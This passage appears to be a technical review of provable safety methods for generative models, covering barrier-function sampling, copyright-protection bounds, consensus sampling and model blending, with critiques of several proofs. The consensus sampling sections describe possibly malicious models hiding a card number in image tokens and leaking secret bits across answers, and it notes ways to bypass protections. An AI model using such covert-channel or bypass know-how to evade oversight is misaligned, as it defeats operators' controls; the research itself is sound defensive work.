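Critic guidance makes harmful output less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) aim to guarantee safe output. They use a barrier function h(x), as *Safety-Guided Flow* does, which is negative only for forbidden outputs.

Pure noise almost never satisfies the constraint, and forcing it to do so at once would ruin the sample. The method therefore adds an allowance a, which starts large enough to permit the initial noise and shrinks to zero by the last step. The sampler keeps track of

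H = h(x) + a

and requires each step to satisfy

H(after) ≥ (1 − κ) · H(before)

where κ is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1.

Suppose the output is a single number that must not exceed 1, so h(x) = 1 − x. The noise starts at 3, where h is −2, so the allowance starts at 2. Over four steps it falls to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the ceiling on x from 3 to 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. If κ is 0.5 and the first step takes x to 2.2, then H is 1 − 2.2 + 1.5 = 0.3. H must therefore be at least 0.15 after the second step, so x can be at most 1.85. If the model's own step would reach 1.7, the sampler does nothing. If it would reach 2.1, the sampler subtracts 0.25, the smallest correction that works.

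With many numbers, the smallest correction has a simple formula. If H would fall short by d, the sampler adds

d · ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

to the sample. This is exact when h is linear and approximate otherwise.

### What the theorem proves

By the main theorem, the final sample satisfies h(x) ≥ 0 if every step satisfies the condition on H. The allowance makes H nonnegative at the start, and each step keeps it nonnegative. At the end the allowance is zero, so H equals h. The sampler draws each step's random noise before it computes the correction, so the result holds for every possible sequence of noise. It doesn't depend on the quality of the diffusion model or the shape of the permitted region.

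The theorem assumes that the sampler satisfies the condition exactly, but the published algorithm uses the approximate formula. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how much the resulting errors could accumulate. In one image test, the largest error in a single step was between 5.81 and 22.69, depending on how the allowance shrank, while the final tolerance was 0.005 per pixel. Later steps evidently made up for this, since no final sample in any experiment broke its constraint, but the proof doesn't guarantee that result for the algorithm they ran. A developer who knows h can compute it for the finished sample and discard any failure, which would restore the guarantee with little extra computation.

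A second theorem is meant to limit how much the corrections change the model's distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its bound is the sum of the squared corrections, each divided by the noise level at its step, so early corrections, made when the noise is high, would add little to the bound. But the theorem is wrong as stated, because its proof treats the noise as still random even though the correction depends on its value. Suppose κ is 1, the last step would draw from N(0, 1), and the constraint forbids positive numbers. The smallest correction that satisfies the constraint moves every positive draw to exactly 0, so half the outputs are exactly 0, a value the original model produces with probability zero. The true divergence is therefore infinite, but this step adds only ¼ to the bound. Early corrections may still do less damage than late ones in practice.

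### What the experiments covered

Gadginmath and colleagues tested three kinds of output, each with a constraint that they could write as a formula:

- **Physics:** a model generated paths of the Lorenz system, a well-known chaotic system, and the constraint limited how far a path could depart from the equations. Without it, the paths had the right butterfly shape but were physically wrong.
- **Images:** a model of bedroom pictures had to reproduce a given window, 50 by 70 pixels, at a fixed place, or keep the lower third of the picture near a set colour.
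- **Robot motion:** a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block, and the constraint limited how jerky its planned path could be.

In the robot test, the original model broke the limit about 14 times per episode. The constrained sampler never broke it in 100 episodes and had the same average task score, 0.92. Planning time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds. In the window test, the added time was about 13%.

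The window test also shows that early correction isn't always enough. When the sampler stopped correcting with 5% of the process left, the window was intact. Stopping with 30% left lost the fine lines in the glass, and stopping with 90% left lost the whole window. *Safety-Guided Flow* got its best results against nudity by steering only at the start, probably because nudity depends more on the overall layout than on exact pixels.

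The method was less successful on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where a decoder turns the final latent into the image. The window appeared in the right place but was blurred and had the wrong colours. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder not being exactly reversible. That can't be the full explanation, because they applied the constraint to the decoded image, so any latent that satisfied it would have decoded to a correct window. Either the linear approximation fails when the constraint is applied through a decoder, or no latent decodes to exactly that window.

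### Why the proof doesn't extend to harmful meaning

No formula defines nudity or violence in terms of pixels, so Gadginmath and colleagues tried using classifier scores from CLIP and other neural networks instead. On several occasions, the classifier gave an unsafe sample a high safety score, so the barrier condition held and the sampler made no correction. They conclude that an unreliable barrier cannot formally guarantee safety in the intended sense.

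A classifier with a low error rate doesn't solve this. Suppose an adversarial prompt makes 90% of a model's images harmful, and the classifier misses 5% of harmful images and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A perfect sampler would draw only from the images that pass. Harmful images that pass make up 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the model's original output, and harmless images that pass make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so a third of the sampler's output would be harmful. Every sampled image would satisfy the constraint, so a test that used the same classifier would measure an unsafe rate of zero. An ordinary filter that rejected flagged images and tried again would give the same result.

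Steering could do worse than the filter. The smallest change that makes a classifier accept an image is also what an attacker looks for, and it may not remove anything harmful. Later denoising may erase some of these changes, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A critic trained to resist attacks would help, as would a second critic not used for steering. Consensus sampling offers a different kind of guarantee, based on agreement among several whole generative models.

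*Safety-Guided Flow* has a related gap. Kim and colleagues assume that the push moves a sample towards safety, and they list this assumption as a limitation. Nobody can check it for nudity, because nobody has a formula for the boundary between safe and unsafe samples.

### Where exact constraints exist

Robot planning suits barrier functions much better, since engineers can often write down the forbidden region, such as the space an obstacle occupies or the limits of a joint. Several planners built on diffusion or flow matching use barrier functions. *HardFlow* (2025) imposes its constraints only on the final plan, because constraining the noisy intermediate plans can reduce quality. In its robot-arm test, every HardFlow plan was safe, while a method based on barrier functions failed to produce safe plans.

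Even here, the constraint has to apply to the numbers that the diffusion model generates. Gadginmath and colleagues limited the jerkiness of planned positions, which they could compute directly from the plan. To rule out collisions, they would also need a model of how the arm and the block respond to each command, and the guarantee would depend on that model's accuracy.

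## Consensus sampling: returning only what several models agree on

A critic can only block harm that it detects. It can't detect a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture, or tell whether a picture copies the training data unless it has the original to compare. Consensus sampling instead compares several generative models. It returns an output only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. Otherwise it may return nothing, which researchers call abstention. The idea comes from work on copyright.

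### Near access-freeness

To prove copying under US law, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. The law allows similarity that arises by chance. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a mathematical condition. They compare a model p with a "safe" model that never had access to a protected work C. In its strictest form, p is near access-free if, for every such work and every possible output y,

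p(y) ≤ 2^b · safe(y)

The number b, measured in bits, limits how much more probable an output can be than it would be without access. For example, suppose the safe model would produce something close to a certain poem one time in a trillion. If b is 10, p produces it at most about one time in a billion.

The inequality also holds for any set of outputs, so the proof doesn't need a formula for "substantially similar". But the inequality allows copying when the user pastes the whole work into the prompt and asks for it back, because the safe model would then copy it too.

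### Two models trained on separate data

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would cost far too much. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train one model on each half, q₁ and q₂. If each work appears in only one half, one of the two models never saw it. The remaining task is to build a model that stays close to both, and they give two ways:

minimum: p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z

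product: p(y) = √(q₁(y) · q₂(y)) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the minimum, Z is the overlap between the two models, and b is at most log₂(1/Z). If the overlap is one half, b is at most 1, so no output is more than twice as probable as it is under the safe model. With the product, the bound is 2 · log₂(1/Z), but it applies only to an average over outputs.

Suppose q₁ reproduces one memorised picture half the time, q₂ reproduces a different one half the time, and otherwise both draw from the same harmless distribution. Each memorised picture has zero probability under the other model, so both constructions remove both pictures and leave only the harmless distribution.

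The split protects a work only if all its copies are in the same half. If a work can appear in up to m training examples, the developer needs m + 1 parts to be sure that at least one part lacks it. A famous painting may appear thousands of times in web data, so the developer would first have to find and remove the duplicates.

Vyas and colleagues applied both constructions to small language models, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. When they used the minimum construction with the larger model, the average b per token was 7% of the token's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If that average holds for a protected text, the probability of copying it by chance falls with its length much faster than the allowance grows.

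### Rejection sampling with a diffusion model

The constructions are harder to use with diffusion models. The product's score is the average of the two models' scores, but Du and colleagues showed that following combined scores doesn't sample from the product. Vyas and colleagues therefore offer a third version, which draws an output y from any model p, even one trained on all the data. It accepts y if p(y) is at most 2^b times y's probability under each of the two half-data models, and otherwise draws again. If it accepts a share ν of its draws, the final bound is b + log₂(1/ν) bits.

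This version still needs the probability of an image, which is hard to get from a diffusion model because many denoising paths can end in the same image, and their probabilities would all have to be added up. The probability of a single path is easy to compute because each step draws from a known bell curve, so the researchers compared whole paths. A bound on paths also holds for the images they produce. But comparing paths is stricter than necessary, since two models could be equally likely to produce an image and still favour different paths to it.

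They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after adding many copies of two extra images to stand for copyrighted works. The copies made up about 2% of the training data, and each image went into a different half of the data. All three models reproduced the added images they had trained on. With b set to 500, the sampler rejected 3.5% of draws, and the researchers found no copies among 2,000 accepted images, compared with about 70 they could have expected without the method. The rejected paths formed a clearly separate group, and all the images in it were copies.

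Vyas and colleagues argue that even a factor as large as 2^500 can give a useful guarantee, because a typical CIFAR-10 image has a probability of around 2^−7,680, so the chance of an exact copy would still be below 2^−7,000. That estimate doesn't cover near-copies, which the safe model is more likely to produce by accident. The test was also easy, because the researchers knew which images to separate. They trained all three models with the same random noise to make them more alike. A later method for diffusion models avoids comparing paths by switching between two models during a single run.

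### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-freeness doesn't rule out verbatim copying. The first proof relies on the division by Z. Suppose q₁ was trained on a certain book and returns it with certainty when a prompt describes the book's ideas. The other model has never seen the book and gives it a probability of one in a trillion. The minimum of the two probabilities is one in a trillion for the book and zero for everything else. Dividing by Z, the sum of these minimums, raises the book's probability to 1.

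This doesn't contradict the theorem, because b for that prompt is about 40 bits, so the bound allows the copy. The user has typed only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, so the fault lies with the model. Cohen's example is artificial because its training program deliberately stores every work under a description of its ideas. But a model that has strongly memorised a picture might similarly reproduce it when given its caption.

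Keeping b small for every prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because a user can ask many times. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. With b at 0.1, another model can answer "1" with probability 0.536 when a certain bit of the training data is 1, and 0.464 when it is 0. After a few thousand repetitions, the user can be almost certain of the bit, and with enough queries could recover the whole dataset the same way.

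Cohen also reviews an attack on text-to-image models by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. When the prompt was a training image's own caption, a single draw infringed 0.40% of the time, and choosing the closest match from many draws raised this to 13.64%. Prompts optimised for the attack raised the rate to 8.52% for a single draw and 77.36% for the closest match. The attackers' version of the sampler kept a fixed share of the draws instead of applying a fixed limit, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of weakness.

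The legal argument for near access-freeness also has a gap. Cohen agrees with the legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that a defendant can't escape liability by showing that a model without access to the copyrighted work might have produced the same thing. Near access-freeness can help only by making outputs similar to the work rare.

Cohen's alternative, clean-room protection, covers a user's whole interaction with the model. If someone would rarely copy a work when using a model trained without it, they should also rarely copy it when using the real model. Cohen proves that differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model, provides this protection if no protected work influences more than one example. Building such a dataset seems feasible for tens of thousands of items, but Cohen considers it hopeless for training a large model from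 scratch.

### The consensus sampling algorithm

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the copyright method to cases where some of the models may be malicious. They are mainly concerned with harms that no inspection of the output can reliably find, such as hidden messages in images or security holes planted in code. The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The operator also chooses R, the maximum number of attempts. The sampler then does the following:

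1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output y from it.
2. It computes the probability of y under each of the k models.
3. It returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects y, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains.

The table shows two cases with three models, of which the operator assumes two are safe.

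| Probability of y under each model | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010, 0.008, 0 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 2 in 3 |
| 0.9, 0.000001, 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 1 in 300,000 |

In the first case, two models roughly agree, so the sampler can return the output even if the third model gives it a probability of zero. In the second, one model gives a high probability to an output that the others would almost never produce, so the sampler nearly always rejects it. The sampler would also reject an excellent answer that only one model could find. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because that model could be the malicious one.

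### Why the risk is bounded

In any one attempt, the chance of drawing y is the average of its k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest values. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever ones they are. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and all R attempts gives the main theorem:

probability of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models

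The theorem holds for any definition of "unsafe", including one nobody has written down, and for any behaviour by the other models. Unlike the barrier-function theorem, it doesn't depend on a classifier being right.

With two models and s = 1, the outputs that consensus sampling returns follow Vyas and colleagues' minimum distribution. But it abstains when the overlap between the models is small, whereas the earlier method scales the probabilities up. In Cohen's example of the memorised book, the chance of acceptance is about two in a trillion, so consensus sampling would almost certainly return nothing.

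The bound depends on how often the safe models produce the harm themselves. With ten attempts, the limit is one in 100 million for a harm they produce one time in a billion, but 50% for a harm they produce 5% of the time. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, used similar figures to explain why the method does little against ordinary jailbreaks. It suits harms that a safe model would almost never produce by accident. Even for hidden messages, the benefit depends on length. An ordinary output matches a one-bit secret half the time by chance, so consensus can hardly reduce that rate. In a simulation with 64-bit strings, it suppressed longer messages much more strongly.

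### A hidden message in an image

Kalai and colleagues also ran a small test on images with Janus-Pro-7B, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole image, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. The test therefore doesn't show how well consensus sampling would work with diffusion.

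The researchers wrote 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and set up three sources of images. Two were ordinary, and the third used the same model but hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its choice of tokens. Its images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from each of the 150 the researchers checked.

| Method | Abstained | Returned a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
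| Picking a source at random | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

The 33% rate follows from the design because one in three sources was unsafe. On its own, a result of zero across 30 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as 12%, though the theorem implies a far lower rate here.

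The abstention rates are lower than an operator should expect, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly. An ordinary image therefore has probabilities of p, p and 0 under the three sources, which gives it a three-in-four chance of acceptance. Two thirds of draws are ordinary, so each attempt succeeds half the time. Four attempts should all fail about 6% of the time, so the observed abstention rate of zero was partly luck.

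### Overlap and abstention

Models from different developers agree much less. The probability of abstention is exactly

(1 − Z)^R

where Z now stands for the average of the s smallest probabilities, summed over all outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The sampler then abstains at most 35% of the time with 10 attempts and 0.5% with 50. But going from 10 attempts to 50 also makes the limit on risk five times as high. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case.

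A useful limit on abstention also requires most of the models to be safe. Otherwise, the unsafe models can make the sampler abstain on every request, although the limit on risk still holds if s is set correctly.

The overlap between real models may be tiny, especially for long outputs. Two language models might differ only in punctuation, but over a long text these differences can build up until neither model would be likely to produce the other's output. Images consist of many values or tokens, so they probably have the same problem. Overlap is much easier to get when the answer is a single fact or a yes or no.

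Kalai and colleagues suggest letting several powerful models give short hints to a small, trusted model, which would then write the output. They also consider multiplying the chance of acceptance by 2^L, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but multiplies the limit on risk by the same factor.

Work on copyright has produced more practical methods for language models. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) combines models trained on different data and reports much less copying with no loss of quality. It assumes that the protected material can be separated between the models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses one model trained only on permissively licensed text and a stronger one trained without that restriction. It limits how far the output distribution may move from the first model's over the whole text.

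### Shared faults, repeated queries and cost

Consensus sampling does not protect against a harm that most of the models readily produce, or against an adversarial prompt that works on most of them. For example, models trained on the same unfiltered web images might readily produce pornography. Kalai and colleagues expect models from different groups to fail more independently, but the outputs of such models also tend to overlap less. Several fine-tuned copies of one model would overlap more and share more faults.

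The theorem also covers only one request at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that unsafe models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per answer, which is about 2.3 bits when R is 4. The card number in the image test was 67 bits, so the limit wouldn't prevent it from being leaked over 29 or more answers. The proof assumes that each model's reported probabilities are accurate.

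Consensus sampling takes more computation than most of the other constraints because the operator has to run k models. Every attempt requires one full generation and k probability calculations. Someone who holds the weights can avoid the comparison by sampling from a single model. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their protected system could still contain its whole training set, since it includes the models that memorised it.

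### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which removes abstention because it is a nuisance for users. The method runs the original algorithm for the first R attempts but also stores every rejected output. If all the attempts fail, it shortlists up to s outputs that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave it, and it returns the output with the largest total.

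This last step is meant to stop unsafe models from blocking good answers by assigning them very low probabilities. But it also favours outputs to which a few models assign very high probabilities, the pattern that consensus sampling was designed to reject. In the hidden-message setup with four attempts, all four fail one time in 16. In 59% of those cases, at most one of the four rejected draws is an ordinary image, so the hidden message is shortlisted and selected. The new method would therefore return the hidden message for nearly 4% of requests, where the original would abstain.

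The limit on risk gains an extra term for this:

R × average risk of the safest s models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because Z is above zero. But if Z is one in a billion, the term is still almost equal to ρ after 100 attempts, so the guarantee is weakest when the models overlap least.

In the paper's simulations, the average "safe rate" rose from 13% with consensus sampling to 77%, and abstention fell from 76% to zero. The safe rate is the share of requests answered by a safe model, so abstentions lower it. The share answered by unsafe models also rose, from about 12% to 23%. Those answers were not necessarily harmful. The paper simulated unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones, and it did not judge the content of their answers.

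## Copy-protected generation: switching models between timesteps

Consensus sampling and Vyas and colleagues' rejection method both finish an output before testing it, so each rejection wastes a full run of the sampler. *CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) tries to get similar protection in a single run by combining two models while the image forms. In one version, the sampler alternates between the models. The same idea could pair a safety-trained model with its unrestricted original, although *CPR* deals only with copying.

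### Borrowing from private images

CPR is meant for a company that wants to use its collection of private images without reproducing them. The company also has a "safe" model that was not trained on the collection. When a user enters a prompt, the system finds the closest private images and uses them to guide generation. If someone withdraws an image, the company only has to delete the file, because no model was trained on it.

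Training a new model on the retrieved images for every request would take far too long. Golatkar and colleagues instead use Stable Diffusion unCLIP, which accepts a CLIP embedding of an image as its prompt, and give it the average embedding of the retrieved images. The "private" model is then a mixture of two predictions:

private score = w₀ · (score for the user's prompt) + w₁ · (score for the retrieved images)

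This mixture can copy the retrieved images, so CPR combines it with the safe model in one of three ways:

- **CPR-KL** averages the safe and private scores at every step. Its target is the square-root product from Vyas and colleagues' work on near access-freeness.
- **CPR-Min** uses whichever model has the larger prediction error at each step. A larger error means a lower probability, so this approximates the minimum of the two distributions.
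- **CPR-Alt** switches to the private model at regular intervals, such as every other step.

CPR-KL doubles the computation, according to the paper, and the other two are meant to avoid this. However, CPR-Min still seems to need both predictions to compare their errors.

CPR-KL averages the private mixture's score with the safe model's score. If the same safe model also supplies the prompt's score in the mixture, as the formula implies, this only halves w₁, the weight on the retrieved images. For example, a weight of 50% becomes 25%.

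### Why only the private steps count

The bound for the switching variants compares whole denoising paths, as Vyas and colleagues' rejection method does. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. When the combined sampler uses the safe model for a step, both give the next image the same probability, so that step cancels out of the ratio of path probabilities, leaving only the private steps.

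Each step draws from a bell curve. If the private model predicts a mean of μ₂, the safe model predicts μ₁, and the sampler draws x, then a private step adds

(‖x − μ₁‖² − ‖x − μ₂‖²) / 2σ²

to the logarithm of the ratio, where σ² is the variance of the fresh noise. Suppose that for one number in the image the safe mean is 1.0, the private mean is 1.2, σ is 0.5, and the draw lands exactly on 1.2. The step adds 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, or about 0.12 bits. With σ at 0.1, the same gap adds 2.9 bits, 25 times as much. The noise shrinks during sampling, so private steps near the end can use up far more of the allowance than early ones.

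Golatkar and colleagues bound the total by

b · Σ 1/σₜ²

where the sum covers only the private steps and b is an upper limit on the difference between the two squared errors. An operator can lower the bound by giving the private model fewer steps. With none, every image comes from the safe model, and with all of them there is no protection.

The amounts also add up over all the numbers in the image, and a Stable Diffusion latent for a 512-by-512 picture has 16,384 of them. If each had the gap in the example, one private step at σ = 0.5 would add about 1,900 bits.

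### What the proofs need

The proof for the switching variants assumes that the bound b exists, but with ordinary random noise it doesn't. In the example, a draw of 2.2 instead of 1.2 raises the step's contribution from 0.12 to about 1.3 bits, and more extreme draws raise it without limit. Whenever the two models predict different means, for any fixed bound, some possible path exceeds it. This doesn't rule out a bound on the average over paths or one that holds with high probability, but the paper claims a stricter bound that covers every output. The problem is worse for samplers that add no fresh noise, because the formula divides by σ, which is then zero.

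A second proof, for continuous time, calculates an image's probability from the errors of the best possible denoiser for one fixed distribution. This formula doesn't apply to a sampler that switches models, because the sampler follows two distributions and the combined denoiser is generally not the best possible denoiser for any single distribution.

CPR-KL has a different difficulty. As Du and colleagues showed, following averaged scores doesn't by itself produce samples from the product. Golatkar and colleagues deal with this by adding extra random moves at each noise level, and their proof needs four conditions:

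- The random moves explore the combined distribution quickly.
- Its score changes smoothly.
- The networks' estimated score changes smoothly too.
- The estimates' errors shrink to zero.

The theorem also lets the number of moves grow without limit. The first condition is doubtful for images, since pictures of different things form separate clusters. The paper justifies the last condition on the grounds that the networks have enough capacity. A real sampler that only doubles the computation can make few extra moves, so the theorem describes an ideal version of the method.

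### What the experiment measured

The tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the safe model and 2,000 photographs from COCO as the private collection. The main measure was TIFA, which uses questions about each picture to score how faithfully it follows the prompt. The safe model alone scored 81.4 out of 100.

| Method | One retrieved image | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved images only | 66.45 | 73.81 | 74.96 |
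| Private mixture, unprotected | 80.49 | 82.06 | 82.21 |
| CPR-KL | 83.16 | 82.67 | 82.78 |
| CPR-Min | 81.92 | 82.02 | 82.25 |
| CPR-Alt | 83.17 | 82.57 | 82.63 |

All three variants scored slightly higher than the safe model, and CPR-Alt gained the most, 1.77 points. The private images may not have caused the improvement, because combining two models can raise TIFA by itself and the experiment had no control that retrieved irrelevant images. Golatkar and colleagues say that CPR keeps what several retrieved images have in common and discards what is unique to each, but the best scores came from retrieving a single image, with no others to compare it to.

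To measure leakage, the researchers estimated how much more probable each generated image was under the combined sampler than under the safe model. Lowering the weight w₁ reduced the largest value they observed, so the setting works in the intended direction, but images outside the sample could have higher values. They acknowledge that the true values can't be computed because diffusion models don't provide exact probabilities. CPR's images also matched their captions well and had low CLIP similarity to the retrieved photographs. The researchers did not try to extract private images through repeated requests, the kind of attack that Cohen describes.

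With its limit set to 1,500, rejection sampling took 5 to 10 times as long as CPR at the same estimated level of protection. It drew from a model fine-tuned on the private collection, while CPR used the images only as prompts. The fine-tuned model may have memorised more of the 2,000 images and so caused more rejections, which would explain some of the difference in speed.

### Compartmentalized models

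An earlier method separates the data more thoroughly. In *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023) train a separate model, or a small add-on for a shared model, on each source of data. They call the result a compartmentalized diffusion model. The operator can remove a source completely by deleting the model or add-on trained on it.

The sampler imitates one model trained on all the data by adding up the parts' scores, each multiplied by the probability that the current noisy image came from that part's data. This formula is exact for perfect networks because the target is a mixture rather than a product. A small classifier can estimate the probabilities. The sampler can instead weight every part equally, or run only one part, picked at random, at each step. The table gives the average FID on three collections of pets, birds and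 cars, where one model trained on all the data scored 5.93.

| Number of parts | Classifier weights | Equal weights | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.73 | 6.73 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 6.48 | 8.29 | 6.73 |
| 8 | 6.54 | 19.20 | 8.36 |

With classifier weights, splitting the data eight ways worsened FID by only about 10%, but those weights don't prevent copying. If the model trained on one part has memorised a photograph, the classifier gives that model nearly all the weight as the sample starts to resemble the photograph, and the sampler reproduces it. Golatkar and colleagues claim copyright protection only for equal weights, which have the worst FID. In their example, a model fine-tuned on one set of photographs reproduced a picture of Big Ben, and averaging it with another model gave a different picture.

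In text-to-image generation without any private retrieval, three models fine-tuned on different parts of COCO reached a TIFA score of up to 83.81, depending on how they were combined. One model fine-tuned on all of COCO scored 81.1. The abstract describes this as a 14.33% improvement, which seems to be how much the gap to a perfect score shrank. The score itself rose by about 3%.

### Blending a base model with an aligned one

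Two newer methods combine a base model with an "aligned" copy, trained further to produce images people prefer. That training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. A weak penalty can lead to images that exploit flaws in the scoring model, while a strong one keeps the copy close to the base model. Finding the right strength normally means training several copies.

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, train one aligned copy and adjust its influence during sampling:

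step = (1 − λ) · (base model's step) + λ · (aligned model's step)

At λ = 0 the sampler follows the base model, at λ = 1 it follows the aligned model, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between them, as classifier-free guidance does. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same rule by raising the base model's bell curve to the power 1 − λ and the aligned model's to the power λ at each step, then multiplying the two. When the curves have equal variance, the result keeps that variance and its mean is the weighted average of their means. If the base model's mean is 1.0 and the aligned model's is 0.6, λ = 0.25 gives 0.9. At λ = 0.5, this is the averaging CPR-KL uses.

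Blending imitates retraining quite well. Manujith and colleagues aligned the image model SDXL at six penalty strengths, then tried to reproduce each result from one of the others. For λ between 0 and 1, the average error on PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, was 0.15% of the average score. That percentage makes the error look smaller than it is, because the retrained models' own scores differed by less than 2%. The error was about a quarter of their standard deviation. Blending was less accurate at larger values of λ. Blending with the base model at λ = 0.25 could also repair a copy that had exploited its scoring model.

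Cheng and colleagues also blend several aligned copies, each trained for a different goal. A faster version runs only one copy at each step, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the blending weights. They prove that in continuous time this gives the same distribution as averaging the copies. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it took 5.64 seconds per image instead of 11.11 and gave similar preference scores. But the equivalence can fail when the number of steps is limited. With eight compartmentalized parts, random choice gave an FID of 8.36 and averaging with equal weights gave 19.20, so the two methods were not sampling from the same distribution. The equivalence probably holds better when the models are similar, as lightly fine-tuned copies are.

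Both papers measure qualities such as attractiveness and fit to the prompt, and neither tests harmful content in its main experiments. If the aligned copy had been trained for safety, λ would control how much of that training to apply, and anyone running the code could set λ to zero.

### Setting the weights from requirements

In all of these methods, someone has to choose the weights. *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (Khalafi, Hounie et al., 2025) instead calculates them by requiring that the combined distribution's largest divergence from any of the given models be as small as possible. The resulting distribution is a product of the models, each raised to a power that serves as its weight. Training finds these weights by repeatedly checking which models the combination has moved too far from and raising their weights.

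One test combined five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained to maximise a different measure of image quality. Equal weights lost up to 30% on some measures, and the calculated weights did better on all five. Another test combined pairs of prompts, such as a pineapple and a volcano, and scored each image on whichever prompt it matched less well. The average CLIP score was only slightly higher with calculated weights (22.9) than with equal ones (22.7). Sampling from the exact product took too much computation for images, so both tests used an approximation.

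This way of combining models isn't well suited to safety, because it is designed to keep the result close to every model. If one model is safe and the other is unsafe, the optimal combination is equally far from both.

The same paper has a more suitable formulation for a single model, which keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring the average reward to reach a chosen level. A developer could use a safety score as the reward. However, Khalafi and colleagues enforce this requirement by fine-tuning rather than at sampling time, and because it applies only to the average, the model could still fail every time on some prompts.

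### Which models can take turns

Two models can share a run only if each can use the other's half-finished output. Both must have been trained with the same kind of noise and the same noise schedule, as Reynaud, Cechnicka and colleagues (2024) state in *JVID*. The models must also represent images in the same way. *JVID* usually starts with a few steps of a video model, which keeps the frames consistent, then alternates between it and an image model, which improves each frame. The researchers trained both models from scratch to make them compatible. A base model and its fine-tuned copy normally meet these conditions already, but two models from different companies often don't, so switching won't work for many of the pairs most likely to have different faults.

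Other researchers switch models to save computation. T-Stitch, for example, uses a small image model for the early steps and a large one for the rest. Sedykh, Sorokin and Malykh (2026) tried this with text diffusion in *Not All Denoising Steps Are Equal*. They replaced a 12-layer network with a 4-layer one for a quarter of the 1,000 steps, which saved about 17% of the computation. Text quality suffered most when the small network ran in the middle. It suffered least when the small network ran at the beginning and end, which made the text 3.4% less predictable to another language model. They found the same pattern when they searched through 210 schedules in which the small network ran 40% of the steps.

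These results show that a weaker model can take over some steps with little loss of image quality, which would matter if safety training had made a model worse at generating images. But they only measure quality, and the steps that most affect quality may not be the ones that determine whether an image is harmful.

### When an image's content is settled

A safety-trained model can only keep something out of an image if it is in use during the timesteps when that content forms. This timing varies a great deal. *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) investigated it by changing Stable Diffusion's prompt partway through a run. When the prompt switched from "green apple" to "red apple" after five steps, the apple stayed green. But when it switched from "fox" to "dog" halfway through a 30-step run, the model still drew a dog.

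*SPARE* is a concept erasure method that uses such tests to decide which timesteps to train on. One experiment trained the model for 50 steps to replace one artistic style with another, using only early timesteps, only late ones, or all of them. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the old style, so lower is better.

| Style replaced | Early timesteps | Late timesteps | All timesteps |
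|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, by Cartoon | 52% | 0% | 22% |
| Color Fantasy, by Comic Etch | 76% | 26% | 34% |
| Artist Sketch, by Bricks | 50% | 82% | 38% |
| Cartoon, by Cold Warm | 66% | 100% | 88% |

The window also depends on the replacement. For Angelina Jolie, the test gave a window of timesteps 100 to 600 when the replacement was Jennifer Lopez, and a noisier window of 300 to 900 when it was Vin Diesel, who looks much less like her. Finding each window requires a person or a classifier, and Mola and colleagues did not test the method on nudity or violence.

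Compartmentalized models also make broad choices earlier than fine ones. When one part was trained on birds and another on cars, the sampler settled on one part within about 10 steps, but it took almost half the run when both were trained on birds.

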